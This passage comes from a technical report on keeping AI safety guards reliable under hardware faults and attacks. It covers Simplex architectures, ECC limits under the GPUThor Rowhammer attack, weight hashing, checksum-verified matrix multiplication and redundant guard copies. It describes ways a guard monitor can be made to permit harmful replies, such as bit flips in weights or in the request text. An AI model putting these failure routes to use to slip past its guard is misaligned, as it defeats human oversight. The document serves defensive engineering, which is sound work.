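The main advantage of the design is that the guard would get sensor readings from individual blocks of the chip, which a guard on another host could not easily get. It would also have its own arithmetic units, so a stuck bit in the main chip would not directly corrupt its calculations. But the design is a poor choice for an operator whose main concern is heat, power or physical attack.

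### Freedom from interference

Car makers have long had to run safety-critical and less critical software on the same electronics. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, gives safety functions a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Functions such as the music system need only ordinary quality management. Where both kinds of function share a system, engineers must show "freedom from interference", meaning a failure in the less critical part cannot spread to the more critical one.

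Without freedom from interference, less critical software must meet the same safety level as the more critical software it runs alongside. TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), a white paper from a company that sells tools for this work, gives an example in which 136 components unrelated to safety would have to meet the stricter level. Similarly, if a guard shared a chip with its generator without this protection, the serving engine, the driver and the generator would all have to meet the guard's standard, which is hardly realistic.

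The traditional solution is to use separate devices, such as one controller for a car's brakes and another for entertainment, according to CentOS, a Linux project that also works on software for cars. On a shared processor, engineers use memory protection to keep one program from overwriting another and timers to make sure each gets its turn. The timers matter for a guard because its verdict is useless once the reply has gone out.

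Some chips offer stronger separation. Texas Instruments builds a "safety island" into its Jacinto processors, with its own voltage, clock and reset circuits, and it can keep working when the rest of the chip crashes. Arm designed the Mali-G78AE, a GPU for cars and industrial machines, to be divided between workloads, and says the partitions can be shown to be completely separate. For a robot, hardware like this may be easier to justify to a safety assessor than a partition designed mainly to share a server GPU among customers.

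The requirement of freedom from interference works well for a guard that is a large neural network, because it concerns what can reach the guard from outside. Engineers don't need to understand the guard's billions of weights to show that the generator cannot write to the guard's memory. A probe cannot meet the requirement, however, because its input comes from the generator.

The requirement covers only failures that spread from one part to another. A voltage drop that affects both parts at once is a common-cause failure, which ISO 26262 covers under the broader requirement of independence. Even a completely independent guard can still make wrong judgments.

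### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a complex controller without having to prove that it is safe. It dates from the 1990s, and its original purpose was to test new controllers on dangerous equipment. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. If x is the state of the machine, a high-performance controller proposes the action Cₚ(x), and a simpler, trusted controller offers Cₐ(x). A decision module then selects

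u = Cₚ(x) if it judges that action safe, and u = Cₐ(x) otherwise.

The trusted controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, which rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

Designing the decision module is the hard part. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the module computes every position a car could reach within a short time and switches controllers if any of them overlaps an obstacle. This works because engineers can write down how a car moves and what counts as a collision.

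A fixed refusal message is a chatbot's simple counterpart to the trusted controller in Simplex. But the guard would be the decision module, and engineers cannot verify a large neural network as they would a small switching program. They also have no equation for determining whether a reply gives real help with a weapon. The decision module, which Simplex most needs to be trusted, would therefore be untrusted.

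More recent versions of Simplex only partly solve this problem. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup controller doesn't have to be verified in advance if the system checks that controller's plans during operation. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. The networks didn't have to be trustworthy because exact rules decided which commands to carry out. The shadow models in a 3D Guard-Layer would need the same kind of check if they took over a robot.

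Guards can still usefully follow Simplex by giving a small component the final decision wherever an exact limit exists. On the delivery robot, the rule checker should be able to override both the generator and the learned guard to keep the speed below its cap. It should run on separate hardware, because Simplex by itself doesn't stop one fault from disabling all three parts. Designers also need to choose the robot's safe action carefully, since stopping isn't always safe.

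The designer must also decide when to return control. In the traditional design, the backup stays in charge permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the complex controller take over again and retrains it after mistakes. Returning control makes sense after a transient fault, but after a stuck-at fault the complex controller would fail again. Retraining it on the damaged hardware might fit it to the damage, as happened to the simulated image classifier in Deutsch and colleagues' study.

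### Small and separate, or large and shared

An operator with limited hardware may have to choose between a large guard on the generator's chip and a small one elsewhere. Suppose that the large guard normally misses 2% of harmful replies and the small one misses 5%. Let d be the share of harmful replies that come from machines on which a fault makes the large guard permit everything. The large guard's overall miss rate is then

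d + (1 − d) × 0.02.

This exceeds 5% only if d is above about 3.1%. If one machine in 1,000 is defective and produces no more harmful replies than the others, d is 0.1% and the large guard misses 2.1%, so it is clearly better even under the pessimistic assumption that it fails completely on every defective machine.

The fault may also weaken the generator's refusals, but a defective machine would have to produce harmful replies about 32 times as often as a healthy one before the small guard did better. The calculation also leaves out faults in the small guard's own hardware, and including them would favour the large guard further. For natural faults, an operator should normally choose the guard that judges content better.

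A small difference between the guards can reverse this conclusion. If the small guard missed 2.1% instead of 5%, the two would be about equal. Small guards can be quite good, as the Gemini probes show, although a probe would lose much of the benefit of separate hardware. An operator should give the small guard the same text as the large one, including the prompt, before measuring the difference.

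An attacker who can cause faults in the shared chip at will can push d close to 100% for their own requests, and then even a mediocre separate guard is much better than a large shared one that no longer works. If attackers can only send prompts, the large guard is again the better choice.

Operators who can run both guards should release a reply only when both permit it. If the large guard fails, the small one still stops 95% of harmful replies, assuming it does no worse on replies from a faulty generator. The small guard has to check every reply, not only those the large guard has flagged. Requiring both to agree also blocks more harmless replies. If one guard wrongly blocks 0.5% of them and the other 1%, together they block up to 1.5%.

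### Three deployments

The table applies this to the chatbot company, the delivery robot, and a firm that rents cloud GPUs for an agent that writes and runs its own code. The firm's main reason to separate the guard is the agent, whose code counts as a co-tenant.

| Decision | Chatbot in the company's own data centre | Agent on rented GPUs | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Separate hosts, about 13 of the 250 servers plus spares | Separate host that the agent's code cannot reach. With only one server, a separate GPU and virtual machine | Learned guard on the shared module, rule checker on a small processor with its own clock and voltage regulator |
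| Choice of guard | The large guard that judges content best, reading prompt and reply. A probe can be added but should not decide alone what the large guard sees | The best guard that fits on the second machine, plus exact rules for the agent's commands | The best guard that runs fast enough, with the rule checker able to override it |
| Confidential computing | Unnecessary while the company trusts its own administrators | Yes, if the firm does not trust the cloud company. Ask about voltage and clock settings | Not NVIDIA's version, which needs a server CPU that supports it. Lock the settings and encrypt the weights |
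| Main things still shared | Building, network, administrators, chip design | Cloud company's staff and network, probably chip design | Battery, case and heat. Generator and learned guard also share memory and arithmetic units |
| Reason to separate further | A design flaw in the accelerator, which would justify a guard on a different chip | Evidence that the agent's code can reach the guard's host | Tests in which one fault makes the generator plan something dangerous and the learned guard permit it, in cases that no exact rule covers |

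## Protecting the guard's weights and data in memory

A guard on its own host still keeps its weights in DRAM, often for weeks, and a flipped bit there can affect every verdict until someone reloads the weights. ECC can correct or report many such flips in hardware. Software can also check periodically that the weights have not changed, which catches some errors that ECC misses.

### How ECC corrects one flip and misses three

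Accelerator memory commonly uses a SECDED code ("single error correction, double error detection"), which corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. The 8-bit extended Hamming code is small enough to work through by hand. It stores four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The memory controller then sets bits 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- check 1 covers bits 1, 3, 5 and 7
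- check 2 covers bits 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers bits 4, 5, 6 and 7

Bit 8 makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. For the data 1011, the stored word is 01100110.

When the controller reads the word, it counts the 1s again and adds up the numbers of the checks that fail. If only one bit has flipped, the sum is its position. If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6.

| Flipped bits | Word in memory | Failed checks | 1s in the whole word | Response | Data delivered |
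|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Even | None needed | 1011 |
| 6 | 01100010 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips bit 6 back | 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 01000010 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports an uncorrectable error | None reliable |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 01000000 | 2 | Odd | Flips bit 2 | 0000 |

With two flips, some checks fail although the total is even. A single flip can't cause that combination, so the controller can detect that the word is wrong but can't tell which bits to change. Three flips look the same as one, so the controller changes bit 2, which was right, and delivers a valid word with the wrong data.

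This limit exists because valid words are only guaranteed to differ in at least four bits, so three flips can leave a word one bit away from a different valid word. In the 8-bit code, three flips always have this result. Many longer codes detect some triple flips, because the failed checks correspond to a position that doesn't exist.

Real memory protects longer words, which takes fewer check bits per data bit. NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, but *GPUThor* infers from experiments that the company's workstation cards use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. Full SECDED protection of those 128 data bits needs nine check bits, one more than a byte holds, so NVIDIA's code may miss some double flips, or its layout may differ from the inferred one.

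### ECC under attack

ECC stopped the earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs because they produced so few bit flips that two rarely occurred in the same word. The attack in *GPUThor*, published in August 2026, produces far more. The researchers first ran it with ECC off, on four memory banks in each of four NVIDIA GDDR6 workstation cards.

| Card | Flips per GB, ECC off | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes |
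|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

Even at these rates, SECDED could have corrected more than 99% of the flips, because each was the only one in its 16 bytes, but not the 387 double flips or the two triple flips.

The researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it changed to a wrong value and reported as an ordinary corrected error.

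Press accounts disagree about what the attack achieved with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports a takeover of the host on all four cards, while the security company Kaspersky writes that the researchers did not manage to run code of their choice. The paper demonstrates a takeover with ECC on, but only on the A6000. The Next Web also presents the 387 double flips and two triple flips as results with ECC on, although the researchers counted them with ECC off.

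The miscorrected triple flip gave the attacker control of the host even when the IOMMU, which restricts the GPU's access to main memory, was on. Detected double flips were enough only when it was off. In both cases the attacker had the machine to themselves and spent about four days preparing.

Detected errors were useful to the attacker because the GPU doesn't stop immediately. Programs already running can keep using the wrong data for about 10 milliseconds, which may be long enough for a probe or small classifier to reach a verdict. So before acting on a "permit", the enforcement point should wait slightly longer than that and then confirm that the GPU is still healthy.

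Detecting a memory error correctly can still cause an outage. On these workstation cards, one uncorrectable error ends every program on the GPU, and none can run again until the GPU is reset. Under attack, the A6000 had about one such error an hour and marked itself as due for replacement within 18 hours. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine the error to the program that used the bad memory, so an uncorrectable error in the generator's memory need not shut down a guard on the same card.

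### What the vendors advise

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, summarises it for the people who run its machines:

- Turn on ECC wherever the GPU supports it.
- Turn on the IOMMU and verify that it really restricts the GPU.
- Use data-centre products where security matters more.
- Monitor corrected and uncorrected memory errors, unexpected resets, and the replacement of faulty memory rows with spare ones.
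- Review who shares the GPU and how the system separates their work.

The notice warns against relying on ECC alone, and a driver update does not fully solve the problem either. According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. It is safer to assume that the IOMMU only limits the route, because the miscorrected triple flip got past it.

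NVIDIA's earlier advice to turn on ECC also covered its Jetson embedded modules, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. The robot manufacturer should check whether its module has ECC and whether ECC is turned on.

AMD's security bulletin of December 2025 recommends no particular settings. It says that AMD supports ECC for GDDR6 memory and that ECC will detect corruption from Rowhammer, then fix or report it. This is correct for one or two bit flips, but the bulletin does not address three. It responds to the first GPU attack and predates *GPUThor*, which tested only NVIDIA cards. An operator with AMD cards should still turn ECC on, but should not take the bulletin as evidence that ECC would stop the newer attack.

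Error logs are useful but incomplete. *GPUThor* notes that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops rising. The GPU replaces a memory row only after it detects an uncorrectable error, so a miscorrected triple flip doesn't trigger a replacement. An operator who sees an unusual rise in corrected errors should check the guard's weights immediately, because one of those corrections may have corrupted a weight.

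ECC's overhead is acceptable for a guard. It takes up 6% of memory, or roughly 3 GB on the A6000, and slows the guard by up to 10%, so a verdict that normally takes 100 milliseconds would take at most 110.

### HBM and GDDR7

The attack in *GPUThor* caused no bit flips on the other cards the researchers rented, including the A30 (HBM2), the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X), and the A10, L4 and L40 data-centre cards. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA's notice also mentions no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested. But the researchers tried only one gigabyte of memory on each card, with patterns they had developed for other hardware. They suggest that these cards may have different built-in defences that need a more sophisticated attack, or may not be vulnerable.

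The Next Web reports that the researchers found no bit flips on GDDR7, but none of the cards the paper lists as tested has GDDR7 or HBM3 memory. An operator with H100 or B200 accelerators should therefore record them as untested against this attack.

The on-die ECC that HBM3 and GDDR7 support also hides errors from the operator, whose logs may show no errors while bit flips accumulate. *GPUThor* points out that on-die ECC is still vulnerable to multiple flips, and that Rowhammer attacks have succeeded on DDR5 main memory that has it.

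*GPUThor* argues that a takeover could still work on the A100, which also relies on SECDED, if an attacker could cause triple flips there, but the paper doesn't show any flips on an A100. Two defences would make such attacks harder. One is a stronger code such as chipkill, which can survive the failure of a whole memory chip. The other is counting how often programs access each memory row and refreshing the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Operators can't add either defence to a card they already own.

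### Checking the weights in software

A guard's weights shouldn't change while it runs, so software can detect a change by computing a short number, called a digest, from all the weights and comparing it with a stored value. The digest can be a simple checksum or a cryptographic hash.

1. Before loading the weights, the operator verifies the file against a digest from a trusted source.
2. After loading, the operator computes a second digest from the copy in the accelerator's memory. The two digests may differ, because serving engines often convert or rearrange the weights.
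3. The operator compares the second digest with that of another server running the same version of the guard on the same type of card. This would reveal an error that occurred during loading.
4. The operator stores the second digest on a different host, so that an attacker who takes over this host can't replace it.
5. Software then recomputes the digest at regular intervals and raises an alarm if it has changed.

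A plain sum is a poor checksum because changes can cancel out. If two stored numbers change from 5 and 8 to 4 and 9, their sum is still 13. A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard checksum for files and network traffic, misses only about one in four billion random patterns of damage, which is ample for natural faults. An attacker who can choose the changes could look for a set that leaves the CRC unchanged, so a guard that needs protection against attackers should use a hash with a secret key.

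The accelerator can compute the digest quickly because it already holds the weights, but the check then depends on a chip that may be faulty or compromised. A natural fault in its arithmetic would most likely produce a wrong digest and a false alarm. An attacker who controls the GPU could make it return the old, correct digest. Copying the weights to the host and hashing them there avoids that attack, although the copy still relies on the driver. At 50 GB per second, copying the weights of an 8-billion-parameter guard takes about a third of a second, which is acceptable for an occasional, more thorough check.

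### How often to check

For a guard whose weights take up S gigabytes, on an accelerator with a memory bandwidth of B gigabytes per second, one check takes at least S/B seconds. If the guard runs a check every T seconds, the checks use a fraction

c = S/(B × T)

of the bandwidth. A flip at a random moment remains undetected for T/2 seconds on average. If the guard gives r verdicts per second, the average number of verdicts it gives in that time is

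N = r × T/2.

Suppose a guard has 8 billion weights in BF16 and runs on an RTX A6000 with a bandwidth of 768 GB per second. S is 16, so one check takes about 21 milliseconds. At 20 verdicts per second, the results are:

| Time between checks | Share of bandwidth | Average verdicts before detection | Most verdicts before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.1% | 10 | 20 |
| 10 seconds | 0.21% | 100 | 200 |
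| 1 minute | 0.035% | 600 | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 0.0006% | 36,000 | 72,000 |

These figures assume that the check reads memory at full speed. At half that speed, they double. An H100, which reads about 3,350 GB per second, would need only 5 milliseconds per check. Operators can also divide the weights into blocks, for example 1,000, store a digest for each, and check them in turn. The total checking time is about the same, but no single check delays the guard by 21 milliseconds, and an alarm shows which block to reload.

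Even if the flip makes the guard permit everything, the exposed verdicts are wrong only for harmful requests. With a one-minute interval and one harmful request in 100, an average of six harmful requests would get through.

Checking the weights once a minute is enough for natural faults in most services. The checks add negligible overhead, and without them the wrong weight could stay in use for weeks. Checking every second would reduce the six missed blocks to an average of 0.1, but natural flips that get past ECC are probably too rare to justify much effort on that further reduction.

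Even a one-second interval between checks leaves an attacker enough time, because they need only one wrong verdict and can send the harmful request immediately after the flip. Holding each reply at the enforcement point until the next successful check after its verdict helps more than checking more often. That check detects any flip that was present during the verdict and is still there. With checks every second, this delays a reply by about half a second on average. One check covers all waiting replies, so the overhead remains 2.1%.

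This works because Rowhammer flips normally stay in memory until something overwrites them. It fails against an attacker who can write directly to the guard's memory and so restore the correct weight before the check. A service that shows the reply word by word would also have to run a check before releasing each piece.

When a check fails, the operator should withhold the waiting replies and reload the affected weights from a verified copy. If the same block fails again soon after, the memory may be defective or someone may be attacking it, so the operator should move the guard to another accelerator.

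The delivery robot has less bandwidth to spare, because its processor and accelerator share one memory. If its guard has 1 billion weights in BF16 and the memory delivers 200 GB per second, a check takes 10 milliseconds. Checking before every movement would use 10% of the bandwidth if the robot plans ten movements a second. Checking once a second would use 1%, and the longer wait between checks is easier to accept if the rule checker limits the robot's speed in the meantime.

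### Protecting only the bits that matter

Most flipped bits barely affect a model, so protecting all of them equally may be wasteful. *SAVE*, a system presented at the USENIX Annual Technical Conference in 2025, uses this to protect inference without new hardware. It works in four stages:

1. It identifies the bits whose corruption would do the most damage.
2. It gives the computations that depend on them priority in more reliable memory.
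3. The CPU checks for errors while the GPU keeps working.
4. The system repairs the errors it finds.

In tests on models for vision, robotics and decision-making, *SAVE* maintained accuracy with about 4,000 flipped bits and slowed the models by less than 9%. This shows that software can keep a model usable despite far more flips than natural faults are likely to cause. These results don't include a missed-block rate for a guard.

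The enforcement point would also have to wait for the check's result before releasing a reply. The CPU checks while the GPU continues, so a verdict could otherwise go out before the check finds the error that caused it. Leaving any bits unchecked is risky if the operator expects attackers, since several flips that are harmless individually may change a verdict together. Hashing all the weights avoids that risk and, in the example above, adds less than 9% overhead even with a check every second. But a hash only detects errors, so the guard still has to stop and reload the weights when one is found.

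### What a weight hash leaves out

A guard with intact weights can still give a wrong verdict if other data in memory is corrupted. Some of that data stays constant and is as easy to hash as the weights. The rest changes with every request and needs a different kind of check.

The KV cache is the largest item in memory that changes while the guard runs. A guard with the same structure as Llama Guard 3 stores about 128 KB of intermediate results per token, or roughly 260 MB for an exchange of 2,000 tokens. If each verdict takes half a second and the guard gives 20 verdicts a second, ten requests are in memory at once and take up 2.6 GB. Random bit flips would then hit the cache about a sixth as often as the 16 GB of weights, and each would normally affect only one verdict. ECC is usually enough to protect this data.

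The exception is a cached block that many requests share, such as one holding the guard's policy, which lists what the guard should reject. A bit flip there can affect as many verdicts as a wrong weight, so the operator should hash these blocks along with the weights or recompute them regularly.

The request text can also change on its way to the guard. The letters "b" and "c" differ by a single bit in the usual text encoding, so one flip can turn "bomb" into "comb". The guard would then judge a harmless question while the generator answers the original one. To detect this, the guard's host can return a hash of the text it checked along with the verdict. The enforcement point accepts the verdict only if this hash matches the hash of the text it sent. This also prevents the system from using a verdict meant for another request. The comparison doesn't detect a flip after the guard's host computes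 the hash, for example in the tokens it sends to the accelerator.

Address tables need protection because a wrong entry can lead the guard to the wrong data. If an entry in the serving engine's block table changes, the guard might read part of another customer's harmless conversation. That block would be intact, so a checksum of its contents alone would pass. The checksum also has to include the request's number and the block's position, so that a block from the wrong place fails the check.

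The GPU's address tables are harder for an operator to check, since the driver manages them and changes them as programs request memory. The takeover in *GPUThor* relied on altering these tables. The paper suggests that existing designs for protecting CPU address tables could also work on GPUs, but nobody has measured their overhead there. Until such protection exists, the software that hashes the weights should at least read them through the same address table as the guard. A separate program with its own table might read the correct weights and report no problem while the guard reads something else.

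A probe's weights and the guard's threshold are small enough for the operator to check before every verdict. A linear probe with 8,192 weights takes up 16 KB in BF16. The operator can also store three copies of the threshold in different places and use the value that at least two copies share.

Compiled code is the easiest thing to forget to protect. Lin, Yan and colleagues ruined several models by altering a program library, which a hash of the weights would not have detected. Code normally stays the same after loading, so it can in principle be hashed, but the hash has to cover the copy in GPU memory as well as the file on disk. Some serving engines also compile new routines when they receive an input of a new size. The operator can run all the expected sizes at start-up, record hashes of the resulting code, and prevent the engine from compiling anything later.

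If the driver doesn't allow software to read the code back from the GPU, the operator can reload the code at intervals and send the guard a known-answer test, an input whose correct verdict is known. The test uses the weights, code and address tables together, so it can reveal a serious error in any of them, but only if the error changes the verdict on that input.

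## Checking the guard's computation

Hashing the weights shows that they have not changed in memory, but the accelerator can still multiply them incorrectly. An operator can detect this by adding checksums to the calculation, or by running it more than once and comparing the results.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplications make up most of a guard's computation. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which dates from 1984, checks them by calculating from the inputs what the row and column sums of the result should be. This takes far less computation than the multiplication itself.

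Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). This is their product, C, with its sums:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 72 | |

The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying the row vector (4, 6) by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which are the column sums of C. The row sums of B are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by the column vector (11, 15) gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which are the row sums of C.

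If a fault changes the 43 to 47, column 1 adds up to 66 instead of 62, and row 2 to 97 instead of 93. The error must be where that column and row cross, and subtracting 4 corrects it. *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (2023) describes software that makes this correction during the multiplication. For a guard, the software usually only needs to detect errors, because they are rare enough that the operator can run the guard again. Running it again is also safer than correcting the result, because two errors in different rows and columns give four crossing points, and the software could change the wrong numbers.

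Several errors can cancel out. If 19 and 50 are each 1 too high and 22 and 43 are each 1 too low, all four row and column sums are still correct. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) explains that extra checksums with different weightings can detect multiple faults. Here, a checksum that counts column 2 twice would give 62 for row 1 instead of 63.

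For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, ABFT adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. Processing a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 17 billion multiplications in this layer. Checking the row sums takes about 4 million multiplications and as many additions, if the operator has computed the row sums of the weights in advance.

According to *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), the time overhead can be larger because the checks also access memory, and memory access already limits the speed of most language-model inference. A guard that reads a whole exchange at once and answers in one word should be less affected than a generator, because it does much more arithmetic for each weight it fetches.

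### How much rounding to allow

The sums in the example match exactly because they are whole numbers. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the predicted and actual sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the check needs a tolerance.

The classical tolerance is based on K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. The theory requires K × u to be at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, K × u is about 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers but about 32 with BF16, so the formula doesn't work for many guards.

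Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the differences instead. Khosla ran 20,000 BF16 multiplications of random matrices on a healthy NVIDIA T4 and recorded how far the row sums were from their predictions. From about 80 million differences, Khosla estimated a tolerance that a healthy chip would exceed in only one multiplication in a million. The next step was to flip single bits in the results and count how many flips the check detected:

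| Flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Exponent | 304 of 400 |
| Upper four fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest three fraction bits | 0 of 200 |

The check detected 76% of the exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla set before the experiment. Missed flips in the lowest fraction bits matter less, because they barely change a guard's score and can alter its decision only when the score is very close to the threshold.

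In Khosla's earlier attempts, the check at first added all the row sums into a single total, as some forms of ABFT do to save computation, and it detected none of 1,800 sign and fraction errors. An operator should therefore compare each row separately. The analysis software also had a bug that made the comparison with the tolerance return "no error" when an error made the difference infinite or undefined. The check should treat any result that isn't a finite number as an error.

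A guard with the structure of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 performs 224 weight-matrix multiplications to read one exchange. At one false alarm per million multiplications, it would have a false alarm about every 4,500 verdicts, or every four minutes at 20 verdicts a second. Running the guard again on another chip after each alarm would add only about 0.02% to the work. If the two scores agree, rounding probably caused the alarm. Operators also need to measure the tolerance with their own hardware and guard, since Khosla tested only one type of GPU.

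### What the checksums miss

Errors from defective chips may be harder to detect than flipped bits. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) added checksums to the training of a language model on 15 machines identified as faulty in a production fleet. They used 32-bit numbers so that the classical tolerance would work. The checksums flagged errors frequently on only one of the 15 machines.

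The researchers suggest that many errors were too small to exceed the tolerance, and that some may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The checks also made the chips less busy, which may have made errors rarer. One machine produced errors at every training step when it ran with little interruption, but very few when the researchers paused it to compare every intermediate result. An operator who suspects a chip is faulty should test it under its normal load.

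ABFT doesn't cover nonlinear steps such as normalisation and softmax (which turns scores into probabilities), because the sum of their outputs cannot be predicted from the sum of their inputs. *FT-Transformer* (2025) therefore uses checksums for the multiplications and limits the range of values for softmax. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) derives a checksum for attention, where the output of softmax goes straight into another multiplication. An operator can also run the nonlinear steps twice, since they need relatively little arithmetic.

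ABFT can miss weights that are already wrong when the multiplication starts. Suppose the 5 in matrix B has become 9. C then has the rows (23, 22) and (55, 50), and column 1 adds up to 78. If the chip calculates the expected sum from the damaged matrix, it also gets 4 × 9 + 6 × 7 = 78, so the check passes.

Storing the row sums of B in advance solves much of this problem. The correct B had row sums of 11 and 15, which predict row sums of 41 and 93 for C. The rows of C now add up to 45 and 105, so the check detects the error. An operator should therefore compute the stored sums from a verified copy of the weights. This protects against later changes in memory but not against a file that was wrong from the start.

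A fault can also affect the check itself. If a defective unit turns every product into zero, the predicted and actual sums match because both are zero. The check should treat a predicted sum of zero as an error unless the inputs are all zero. The comparison could also be stuck on "match", which the operator can detect by occasionally giving it a deliberately wrong sum.

### Repeating the calculation

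Running the whole guard twice also covers the nonlinear steps and detects most transient faults in the arithmetic, but it doubles the computing time and can miss permanent faults completely.

Suppose bit 2 of an adder's output is stuck at 0. Engineers count bits from 0 on the right, so this bit is worth 4. The sum 3 + 2 should be 5, or 101 in binary, but the adder returns 001, which is 1. A second run also returns 1, so comparing the two runs doesn't reveal the error.

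Recomputing with shifted operands (RESO) avoids this by shifting both inputs one place left for the second run, which doubles them. The adder now computes 6 + 4 = 10, or 1010 in binary. Bit 2 is already 0, so the fault doesn't change the result, and shifting it back gives 5. The first run gave 1, so comparing the two results reveals the fault.

For this fault, the method works with any two inputs as long as the adder has a spare bit. The first result is either right or 4 too low, and the second, after the shift back, is either right or 2 too low, so the two can agree only if both are right.

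The same idea works for multiplication. *Error Detection Schemes for Barrett Reduction of CT-BU on FPGA* (2025) uses it in a cryptographic circuit that adds a zero to the end of both binary numbers. This makes the product four times as large, so the circuit shifts the result back two places.

RESO is less effective for floating-point numbers, because doubling one normally changes only its exponent. A stuck fraction bit would therefore cause the same relative error in both runs, and comparing them would not reveal it. RESO can still expose a stuck exponent bit. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) gives the example of a bit stuck at 0 that turns 1.25 into 1.25 × 2^−64 but leaves 2.25 unchanged. The same fault would leave 2.5 unchanged, so a second run with 1.25 doubled would give a different answer.

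The second run can detect stuck fraction bits only if it uses different circuits. On some accelerators, the software can do this by rearranging the columns of the weight matrix so that a different processing element computes each result. The order of the additions can stay the same, in which case a healthy chip gives identical numbers in both runs.

An operator can also repeat only the final step, which was the most vulnerable part of the models that Chai and colleagues tested. A guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" needs scores for only two tokens. If the last layer outputs 4,096 numbers, that takes about 8,000 multiplications, which the host CPU can do in far less than a millisecond. A stuck bit in the accelerator's arithmetic would not affect the CPU's calculation, but an error from an earlier layer would affect both results.

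### Running two or three copies

Duplication with comparison runs a second copy of the guard on a separate chip, so the verdict arrives with little delay. It compares the two results and detects transient and permanent faults that make them differ, including wrong weights in one copy's memory. It misses errors common to both copies, such as a wrong weight file or a flaw in the chip's design.

In lockstep, two processors run the same instructions at the same time, or a fixed number of clock cycles apart, and a circuit continuously compares their outputs, so it detects an error almost immediately. Many car controllers use lockstep, and it would suit the delivery robot's rule checker and enforcement point.

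Lockstep is harder to achieve with large accelerators. Ma and colleagues imitated it in software by comparing intermediate results from a healthy and a faulty machine throughout training. They could see where errors arose, but the extra communication greatly slowed training.

With triple redundancy, three copies of the guard vote and the majority decides. This keeps the service running when one copy fails, but it misses more harmful replies than a pair of copies that must both permit a reply. If faults are independent and q = 0.0001, as before, both copies in a pair miss a harmful reply with probability q², or 1 in 100 million. At least two of three copies miss it with probability 3q² − 2q³, or about 3 in 100 million. Voting is therefore most useful where a false block is also dangerous, as with the vehicle on the level crossing.

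Copies on different chip designs can also reveal design flaws, but the operator cannot expect their numbers to match exactly.

| Method | Approximate extra cost | Faults it can detect | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABFT | Under 0.1% more arithmetic in the example above, plus memory access | Transient and stuck-at faults that cause large errors in multiplications | Small errors, nonlinear steps |
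| Repetition on the same chip | Twice the time | Transient faults in arithmetic | Stuck-at faults, wrong weights |
| Repetition with shifted operands | Slightly more than twice the time | Also many stuck-at faults | Wrong weights, stuck fraction bits in floating-point numbers |
| Two copies with comparison | A second chip | Any fault that makes the copies differ noticeably | Shared design, software and weight file |
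| Lockstep | A second processor and a comparison circuit | The same, within a few clock cycles | Shared design, often shared power and clock |
| Three copies with voting | Two more chips | The same, and the service continues | Shared design, software and weight file |
| Copies on different chip designs | A second chip, plus separate software and tests | Also design flaws in one chip | Small errors, faults in the weight file |

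A second copy of the guard can be small compared with the whole service. At the chatbot company, the guard does 5% of the computing, so duplicating it would increase the total by about 5%, or 13 servers. One spare server that repeats the work of each of the 13 guard servers in turn would need less hardware, adding only about 8% to the guard's own. Ma and colleagues suggest something similar for training, based on how Google checked for faulty hardware while training Gemini. The spare could find a server with a lasting defect, but it would check only one verdict in 13.

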